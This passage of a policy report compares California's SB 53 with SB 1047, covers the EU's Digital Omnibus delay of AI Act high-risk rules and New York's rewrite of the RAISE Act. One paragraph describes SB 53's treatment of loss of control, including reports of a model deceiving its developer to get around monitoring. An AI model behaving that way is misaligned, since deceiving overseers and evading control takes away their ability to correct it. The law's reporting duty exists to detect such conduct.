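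The signed law reduced duties for some frontier developers and added them for others. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million would have had every duty under the July text but has only the basic ones under the signed law, while one with $50 million would have had no duties under the July text and now has the basic ones.

The power that the attorney general lost was also limited. Under the July text, the attorney general could have redefined a large developer every year as technology changed, but could not have included poorly resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new law. The signed law lets officials only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold will stay in force until the legislature passes another bill.

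The maximum fine fell for the most serious repeated offenses and rose for minor breaches. Under the July version of the bill, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that endangered life or created a catastrophic risk. The maximum for a first such offense was $1 million. For an unknowing breach that endangered nobody, such as a late report, the maximum was $10,000. A first offender in that category would have had 30 days to fix the problem. The signed law has no such grace period and allows up to $1 million for any breach, although the amount must depend on severity.

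### Who asked for the cuts

In its second analysis, *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the cuts to a wish "to address opposition concerns", but it did not say who had requested each one. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits and why, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

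In a joint letter, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group welcomed the recent amendments but still opposed the bill unless lawmakers changed it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry and to sending the state quarterly summaries that hackers might steal.

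In the same letter, the trade groups argued against the revenue threshold, citing the governor's experts and DeepSeek to show that small companies can build dangerous models. Lawmakers nevertheless raised the threshold fivefold in September, so the change cannot have been a concession to this objection. The increase is easier to explain as a response to the fear, prominent in the campaign against SB 1047, that frontier rules would hurt smaller companies.

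On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, instead urged Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed Europe's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The signed law grants a small part of this request. It does not accept the European code, but it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services allow developers to report incidents under a federal rule instead, provided that rule is at least as strict.

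Anthropic got more of what it had wanted, but it took longer. SB 53 contains much of what the company had proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024, including a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement that developers write and publish their own protocols. It does not include the company's proposal for shared liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic supported SB 53 anyway, writing that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill.

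### What the signed law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. When Newsom signed the law, only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI met both tests, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

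Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. It must not retaliate against protected whistleblowers.

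A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it reduces the risks, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish its reasons within 30 days. In its report on each new model, the developer must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The ban on false statements also covers the developer's claims about following its framework.

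SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 on risks from developers' internal use of their models. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company may use a powerful model for its own research long before customers can buy it, so reports published at release would come too late.

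SB 53 also treats loss of control as a separate danger. SB 1047 covered large-scale harm from a model that acted with little human oversight. SB 53 adds harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if it causes no injury, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

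The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. An employee who suffers retaliation, however, can sue either kind of developer.

SB 53 contains no effective date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's usual rule for new statutes. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the same date. The date 1 January 2027, which appears several times in the text of SB 53, applies to the first reports from state agencies, not to developers' duties.

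### SB 53 beside SB 1047

| Measure | SB 1047, final bill | SB 53, large frontier developers | SB 53, other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; costly fine-tuned versions; large cloud providers | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Above 10^26 operations, with less revenue |
| Duties | Safety protocol, tests, shutdown ability, reasonable care; no release or use at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries; report on internal use | Publish basic facts about each model |
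| Checking | Yearly independent audit; full protocol for the attorney general on request; incident reports within 72 hours | No audit; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; whistleblowers | Same incident deadlines; whistleblowers |
| Penalties and liability | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or under an imminent threat; damages | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm | No fine |
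| Timing | January 2025 for most duties; audits from January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 mainly in the duties it places on developers and in how compliance is checked. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer had fully followed its own protocol, whereas a developer complies with SB 53 if it publishes a weak framework and follows it. SB 53 addresses half of Amodei's 2024 warning about relying on transparency alone, because it penalizes companies for breaking their commitments but not for making weak ones.

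Under SB 53, checking compliance depends heavily on the developer and its staff. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents if they describe the kind of material removed and justify its removal. They must keep the full versions for five years, but the law does not give the attorney general the right to see them on request, which SB 1047 would have granted.

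SB 53's coverage is broader than SB 1047's in one respect. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's $100 million cost test, so cheaper computing will bring more developers into its lower tier instead of reducing the number covered.

### What a breach costs

A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million, or 0.2% of the total, in about 17 and a half hours. A company with $50 billion earns it in less than 11 minutes. SB 1047 would have tied its maximum fines to the cost of the computing used to train the model:

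| Computing cost of the model | SB 1047, first violation | SB 1047, later violation | SB 53, each violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $1 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million |

For a newly trained model, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been at least about ten times the maximum under SB 53, and the gap would have widened as training became more expensive. The attorney general could also have sought damages under SB 1047, including punitive damages. After a disaster, these damages might have been far larger than the fine.

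The comparison changes if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a large developer skips a test it promised in its framework, with a one-in-ten chance that the attorney general finds out and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the skipped test leads to harm (both figures are invented). The maximum fine under SB 53, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is $100,000. For a first violation with a $100 million model, the same calculation under SB 1047 gives $10,000, because that bill would have punished such a lapse only if it led to harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 may therefore be stronger against routine breaches, if somebody finds them.

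Neither sum would worry a developer if running the test meant a delay. A model that earns $1 billion a year brings in $1 million in roughly nine hours. Falsely claiming to have run the test would be a second violation, and the developer would risk another $1 million. Bad publicity and the risk that the lie would be used against it in a later lawsuit would probably deter the developer more than the fines.

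The San Francisco Public Press divided SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million by 50 deaths and arrived at $20,000 per life. But the act fines developers for breaking its rules, and a catastrophe is not itself a breach. A developer that had followed its framework and reported everything on time would owe no fine after a disaster. Breaking several rules could lead to several fines. The act leaves existing legal remedies in place, so victims could still sue.

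### Why the law became milder

The rules became less strict in two steps, which probably have different causes. Wiener gave up the duty of reasonable care, the ban on dangerous releases and the shutdown requirement before he expanded the bill in July. In late August and early September, the bill lost the audits, the highest fines and the attorney general's power to update the law.

The first step came largely from a considered preference for transparency. The governor's experts had recommended disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and had said almost nothing about liability. The July text of SB 53 followed their recommendations closely. It is less clear whether Wiener shared this preference, since he had fought for a much stricter bill the year before.

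That preference does not explain the second step well. Lawmakers removed the audits, although the experts had called third-party assessment essential, and did not add the safe harbor for researchers that might have served the same purpose. They put more weight on company size, which the experts had advised against, and made the thresholds harder to update. Two other late changes fit the experts' advice. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that reports would not overwhelm officials, and had accepted that some sensitive information should go only to the government.

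Competitiveness pressure continued throughout. In August, Meta launched a political fund in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another. Both aimed to discourage AI regulation. At the September hearing, Republican legislator Diane Dixon asked Wiener how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. He replied that safety and innovation were compatible and called the bill "very light touch".

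But the industry's arguments had changed since 2024. Transformer reported that companies now complained mostly in private, about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. In their letter, the trade groups warned of harm to innovation but did not predict that developers would leave California. Competitiveness also does not easily explain the removal of the audits. They would have cost developers nothing until 2030, so removing them in 2025 did not help California compete before then. Companies may have opposed the principle of audits, or expected other states to copy the requirement.

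Fear of a second veto is a more likely reason for the September cuts. SB 1047 had passed both houses in 2024 with stricter terms, so Wiener probably did not need the cuts to get SB 53 through the legislature. SB 53 passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8, close to SB 1047's 29 to 9, but it did better in the Assembly, where it passed 59 to 7 compared with 49 to 15 for SB 1047. Governor Newsom was the remaining obstacle, and his office took part in the discussions that produced the cuts. Even after the cuts, Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the White House, put the chance that Newsom would sign at about 75%.

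This explanation overlaps with the first. If Newsom disliked strict rules because he feared for California's lead, a senator who weakened a bill to suit him was responding indirectly to the competitiveness argument. If Newsom mainly wanted better evidence, the senator was responding to that instead. It is unclear from the public record which concern his office pressed in August, or whether it asked for any particular cut.

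There is less evidence that Wiener weakened the bill to avoid a federal override. He expanded it just after the US Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws, and he cited that vote as a reason to go ahead. The signed law does prepare for federal action. It does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it requires the Department of Technology to recommend federal definitions where they suit the law's purposes. When he signed it, Newsom wrote that California was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". Nobody involved is on record as saying the cuts were meant to make Congress less likely to override the law, though a milder law might have that effect.

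### A better design or a weaker one

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that it requires only judgments that officials are able to make. A court applying SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have had to choose among the disputed methods for measuring catastrophic risk that had troubled Lofgren and Anthropic. Under SB 53, the attorney general need only show that a document is missing, a statement is false or a company has broken its own framework. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called this approach "evidence-generating policy" because the disclosures would help lawmakers target later rules.

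Publishing the frameworks may also restore some of the liability that the bill left out. If most large developers commit to a certain test, a victim's lawyer can tell a jury that a company that skipped it fell below the industry's standard. SB 1047 would have written that comparison into law, whereas under SB 53 the lawyer can only cite the published frameworks, which a court may or may not find persuasive.

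Anthropic also argued that competition tempts developers to cut back on voluntary safety work, and that a law binding all of them reduces that temptation. SB 53 does this only partly. It stops developers from quietly abandoning their promises, but they can still weaken their frameworks openly if they publish a reason. Fines for broken promises also give them an incentive to promise less. The law's effect depends heavily on whether customers, journalists and rivals read the frameworks closely enough to make weakening them embarrassing.

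The strongest argument that SB 53 is a diluted law concerns verification. Transformer judged that without audits the bill was more "trust" than "verify", because catching a company that broke its framework would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. The same amendments left fewer people able to do so safely, because they removed protection for contractors, including outside testers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late changes.

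"Illusion" is too strong for some cases. California's general whistleblower statute still covers an engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company has broken its framework, because breaking the framework violates state law. The engineer has much less protection when reporting a serious danger that breaks no rule, the situation the governor's experts had in mind when they suggested protecting reports of more than violations of law.

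SB 53's treatment of stolen models is harder to defend. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can train away its safeguards and use it without supervision. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, argued that a theft should be a "huge red flag" for the authorities because the injuries come later. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours, and Europe's code gives signatories five days. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a theft need not report it as a theft until somebody has been hurt or killed. Narrowing the definition to exclude trivial incidents was reasonable, but the theft of a frontier model is serious, and it is rare enough that reporting it would have added little work for developers.

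## Europe delays part of the AI Act (2025 to July 2026)

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them to December 2027. The law also eased several other duties, banned tools that make sexual deepfakes and gave the AI Office more power over AI products. It did not change the duties on frontier models.

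### From Draghi's report to a general campaign

In October 2024, weeks after Draghi called for simpler rules in his September report, European leaders asked EU institutions to act on the report as a priority, along with one on the single market by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. In the Budapest declaration of 8 November, they called for a "simplification revolution" that would drastically reduce paperwork, particularly for small firms. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, cited these steps as background to the new law in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement marking the law's adoption.

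From February 2025, the Commission proposed ten omnibus packages, each amending several laws at once. Most had little to do with AI and covered subjects such as farming, defense, chemicals and cars. The AI Act therefore came under review as part of a general campaign against red tape, before most of its rules had begun to apply.

### The withdrawn liability proposal

The first AI measure the Commission dropped was the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. On 11 February 2025 it announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, which had not become law, and it did so that October.

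Someone who sues a company for negligence usually has to prove that the company was at fault, that they suffered damage and that the fault caused the damage. Causation is hard to prove when the evidence is in the company's technical files. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claim was plausible. Once the claimant had proved fault and damage, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise. For AI systems outside the high-risk category, this presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove.

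The Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. It announced the decision just after Vance criticized European regulation at the Paris summit. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the proposal was already in trouble before the summit.

It is unclear whether agreement was out of reach. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, records that governments had held only preliminary discussions and that Poland, which chaired those discussions in early 2025, wanted to continue them. Parliament was divided. Its consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, while Axel Voss, the member in charge, planned to publish a draft report in June.

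People harmed by AI still have some protection under a revised EU law on defective products, which covers software and lets them claim for injury, damage to private property and lost data without proving fault. The law does not cover purely financial loss, so someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system must rely on national law. The withdrawn directive would have helped most in such cases, although it might not have covered harm where a bank employee made the final decision based on the system's recommendation. Verfassungsblog expected the withdrawal to affect victims more than businesses, because companies would have needed advice on each country's liability law with or without the directive.

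### Calls to stop the clock

Some companies and governments also wanted to pause the AI Act itself. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August. In September Draghi asked for a pause in the high-risk rules only, which is close to what the EU eventually did.

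The Commission collected views on digital simplification that autumn. Niestadt reports that several business groups wanted the high-risk rules to apply later, while campaign groups and citizens opposed a delay. Small and medium-sized firms asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. That weakens the claim that the EU had to rewrite the Act to help small firms, although their organizations did want standards and guidance in place before the rules began.

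American pressure continued in August 2025, when President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. The threat may have made the Commission keener to simplify, but it does not explain well why the EU delayed some AI rules and not others. The EU delayed the high-risk rules, which apply to European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as to American software companies, but left in place the frontier duties, which fall mainly on American developers.

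### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature", but it estimated that delaying the high-risk rules would save companies between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission's guidelines call for an assessment when it has a choice between policy options, and it had several ways to handle a missed deadline.

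National governments agreed their position in the Council on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March. Both made the proposal stricter in several places. The table compares the proposal with Parliament's position, as described by Niestadt and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, and with the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

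| Subject | Commission proposal | Parliament's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | When standards or other tools are ready, with a latest date | Fixed dates | Fixed dates |
| Training staff in AI | Companies' duty replaced by one on governments and the Commission | Companies must support training | Companies must support training, with no guaranteed level |
| Registering systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | Dropped | Kept in simpler form | Kept in simpler form |
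| Marking AI-generated content from existing products | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Allowed more widely | Only where strictly necessary | Only where strictly necessary |
| Sexual deepfake tools | No ban | Ban | Ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material |
| AI in products with their own safety laws | AI Act still applies directly | Product laws take over | Product law takes over for machinery only |

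The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to begin six months after it confirmed that companies had the tools to comply, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. If it had confirmed this in January 2027, the rules for hiring and credit would have started in July 2027. Lawmakers instead set fixed start dates, using the latest ones the Commission had allowed. Companies can now plan with more certainty, but the rules can no longer start early. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for these dates. The telecommunications industry had wanted a longer delay, until a year after the standards were in place.

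The hardest issue in the final negotiations was how to regulate AI in products already covered by safety laws. Business organizations wanted those laws to govern it, and Parliament largely agreed. The dispute delayed a deal expected in late April until 7 May. Under the compromise, AI in machinery moves to the machinery safety law, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission may exempt them from particular AI Act duties where the product's own law protects people at least as well.

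Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June.

### What changed

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for products already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
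| National sandboxes for testing AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on tools for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

The grace period for marking applied only to products on the market before 2 August 2026. A company that launched an image generator after that date had to mark its output from the start. Other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, also began in August as planned, as the law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

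Much of the relief for smaller firms goes to a new class of "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They may now write shorter technical documentation for high-risk systems, as small firms already could.

Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the AI Act, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, it is now the lower of the two, so the maximum for a company with €100 million in turnover falls from €15 million to €3 million. This change does not apply to fines for banned practices.

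Most small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified version of parts of the quality management system, an option previously limited to firms with fewer than ten employees. This may be worth more to them, because the quality management system dominated early estimates of compliance costs.

The new bans cover realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell an AI system made to produce such material. It also may not sell a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the law only if they set out to create the material. Paul, Weiss linked the ban to sexual images that people had made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. Lawmakers were therefore willing to add a demanding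 rule to a simplification exercise once the harm was visible.

The AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose models, became the sole supervisor of most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain in charge of some areas, including law enforcement, border control, courts and financial institutions.

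When it supervises these products, the office may inspect premises, demand access to AI systems and impose fines. It may also charge daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to make the company cooperate. For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be almost €7 million a day.

With central supervision, enforcement against the largest developers no longer depends on the country that hosts their European headquarters. That dependence had left most major privacy cases in Ireland unresolved. But the AI Office will need enough staff. The law entitles it to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

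### Whether any frontier duty changed

No duty on frontier models changed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no edits to Articles 51 to 55. These articles contain the threshold of 10^25 operations, the Commission's power to designate smaller models, and all the duties on developers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that lawmakers did not suspend or postpone any of these duties.

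The only change to the Act's chapter on general-purpose models removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Meta refused to sign Europe's code for frontier models, and formal approval might have made the code harder for a company like that to ignore. The loss is probably small, because the Commission can still write common rules of its own if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

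Frontier developers did gain some duties through the products and services they sell. A developer that offers an image generator must take precautions against sexual deepfakes. One that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on what information and technical access it will provide, and it can now face fines if it does not. That duty takes effect in December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk rules. *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Bristows, concluded that makers of such systems now have a clearer legal basis for demanding this help.

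Competitiveness alone does not explain why the EU loosened the high-risk rules and not the frontier duties. The frontier duties govern the models at the center of the race with America and China, and the companies' letter of July 2025 had asked for a pause in them too. However, frontier developers already had a code that explained how to comply, which most of the leading ones had signed, while companies making high-risk systems had no equivalent.

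### The missing standards

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, for example, but does not say how to measure accuracy or what result is good enough. European standards bodies were supposed to supply that detail. Once the Commission has approved a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. Without an approved standard, a company must find its own way to prove compliance, which a regulator may later reject.

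Niestadt found in March 2026 that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to name their national authorities and the bodies that check products before sale. Some companies would have needed approval from a body that did not yet exist. These are good reasons for a delay even if one rejects the competitiveness argument. Daniel Schnurr of the Brussels think tank CERRE, for instance, considered the extra time reasonable.

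However, the standards were late because of failures by standards bodies and governments, so the delay is not evidence that the duties were too strict. The EU could instead have started the high-risk rules on time and held back fines until the standards arrived, much as it had delayed enforcement for frontier models. Companies would then have had to begin managing the risks without being fined for choosing the wrong test.

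The law also weakened the duty to train staff and lowered the maximum fines for mid-sized companies, which missing standards do not explain. Lawmakers justified these changes by the burden on business, and the Cypriot minister who announced the law's adoption called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Competitiveness pressure explains why the EU reopened the Act and added these smaller cuts. The largest change, the delay, would probably have been necessary in some form even without that pressure.

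### What a delay of 16 months costs

The new law delays most of the Act's high-risk rules without changing their content. During the delay, a company can sell a hiring tool without meeting the Act's requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but they mostly help people after they have been harmed, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

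The delay also has a permanent effect. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before their start date unless its maker significantly changes its design. The European Parliament and Council clarified that a company that has sold even one unit by then may keep selling the same type and model without complying. Moving the start date back 16 months therefore extends this exemption to products released during those months.

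Suppose, using invented figures, that a company launches a hiring tool in January 2027 that screens 20,000 applicants a month, and sells it unchanged for four years. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to comply from launch, and the Act would have protected all 960,000 applicants. With the delay, all of them lose that protection, because the tool stays exempt even after the rules take effect in December 2027. If the delay had only moved the start date, only the 220,000 people who applied before then would have lost it.

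A significant change in design ends the exemption, and software companies update their products often, so tools like this one may come under the rules sooner. But the exemption gives companies a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make their products fairer or safer, and to argue that the changes they do make are minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

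On the five measures of stringency, the changes look like this:

| Measure | Weaker | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fewer AI components count as safety-related; more older systems are exempt | Bans on sexual deepfake tools |
| Duties | Lighter training duty; less paperwork for smaller firms | Clearer duties on companies that supply models |
| Checking | Shorter entries in the public register | AI Office supervises the largest developers' products |
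| Penalties and liability | Lower maximum fines for mid-sized firms; liability proposal withdrawn | Fines for suppliers that do not cooperate |
| Timing | High-risk rules start 12 to 16 months later | No change |

The change to safety-related components is partly a redesign. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component. For example, a program that shortens the wait for a lift would be exempt unless its failure could hurt someone. The change to the machinery rules is also a redesign if the Commission writes equivalent requirements on time; otherwise it is a cut.

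### Whether delay invites more delay

The delay rewarded companies that had waited, because those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to. Some companies may now put off preparing in the hope of another postponement. If enough do, many will again be unready in 2027, and that will be an argument for more time.

Lawmakers tried to prevent this by fixing the dates and writing that the Commission should have standards and guidance in place in time to avoid further delays. Fixed dates also remove an incentive to work slowly on standards. Under the Commission's proposal, slow work would have delayed the rules, at least up to the latest date it allowed, and some of the experts who write standards work for companies that the rules will cover.

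The EU still has time to delay the high-risk rules again. The omnibus took just over eight months to go from proposal to law. If the Commission proposed another delay by mid-March 2027 and lawmakers worked at the same speed, it could take effect before the rules start on 2 December. If the standards are ready by then, the strongest argument for postponement will disappear. If they are not, lawmakers will struggle to explain why the reasoning that persuaded them in 2026 no longer applies.

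### Deregulation or decoration

Many critics who saw the omnibus as deregulation were responding to the November proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, called it "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The European consumer organization BEUC objected mainly to the delay, the end of companies' training duty, the loss of registration, the relief for mid-sized companies and the wider use of sensitive data.

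Lawmakers at least partly addressed three of BEUC's objections. They restored registration in a shorter form, kept a weaker training duty and limited the use of sensitive data to strictly necessary cases. Because a training duty remains, companies may not get all of the Commission's largest estimated saving, the €222.75 million a year from removing it. BEUC's objections to the delay and to the relief for mid-sized companies still apply.

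Other critics thought the law did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing the demands does not fix this. She is largely right about the text, since a company that launches a new hiring tool in 2028 will face most of the original requirements. But "cosmetic" understates the effect on people who deal with older systems, some of which will never have to meet those requirements.

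Both groups had doubts about the method. *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, accepted simplification as a legitimate aim but warned of a slide into "simplexification". Amending many laws at once, on a short timetable and without a full assessment, makes it harder to see what each change will do.

### The Commission's wider review

The omnibus is the first of two steps, as the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* explains. The second is a "digital fitness check", in which the Commission is examining the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. Its consultation closed on 11 March 2026, and the Commission plans to publish its findings in the first quarter of 2027.

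Industry wants the review to lead to more cuts. BDI, the main federation of German industry, called the AI omnibus and related measures "a first necessary step" in its *Digital Fitness Check* and asked for further amendments to EU digital law. The Commission seems willing. On 4 November 2026 it published *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, in which Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy, said she intended to continue a "deep cleaning" of digital legislation.

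A week later the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would add nearly twenty specific duties for companies that deal with consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act targets problems such as manipulative and addictive design, and comes with a separate proposal to simplify other consumer rules. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the act.

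## New York adopts California's text and Illinois adds audits (2025 to September 2026)

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill that was stricter than SB 53, the law California enacted that September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and they took most of the new text from SB 53. Illinois also built on California's text in 2026, but it added the yearly independent audits that California had removed.

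### The bill New York passed

Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original bill would have required frontier developers to write a safety plan, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor, and would have barred them from punishing employees who flagged risks. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that lawmakers dropped the audits and the whistleblower protection shortly before the June vote. The audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Bores explained that New York's labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

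The bill was still demanding. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to have safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. They could not release a model that posed such a risk. They also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and show state officials their safety protocols, almost unredacted, on request.

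The bill set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 1047, it would have let the attorney general seek fines before any harm or imminent threat.

### The governor's rewrite

New York governors have an unusual power to change a bill after it passes. By custom, the legislature holds a bill until the governor asks for it, which can be as late as December. The governor can then offer to sign it if legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, the following year. The promise is not legally binding, but MultiState knew of no legislature that had broken one. Hochul had changed about one in seven bills this way, more than any predecessor.

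The RAISE Act's six-month wait gave opponents time to organize. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named NetChoice, a technology trade group, and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, among those that had lobbied unsuccessfully against the bill before the vote. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that advertisements warned overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs in New York. Leading the Future, the political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, attacked Bores, who was running for Congress. Its leaders said state laws like his would let China win the race for AI leadership.

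On 9 December, Hochul sent lawmakers a draft that crossed out the whole RAISE Act and replaced it with wording almost identical to SB 53. AI companies and start-ups had been asking for a text closer to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The draft may have gone further than some of them wanted. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, cites anonymous sources who said Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had preferred parts of the RAISE Act to SB 53.

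The sponsors at first refused to retreat so far, and the talks seemed to stall. The deal they reached on 19 December kept California's text as its base but restored a few of the sponsors' provisions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the main gains as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, instead of California's 15 days, and a new state office to oversee developers. Lawmakers also changed a few words about safety frameworks, so that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, whereas California's text requires it to describe how it "approaches" them.

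Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, eight days after the original law's start date, so the stricter version appears to have been formally in force for about a week. The amendments moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

### What changed between June 2025 and March 2026

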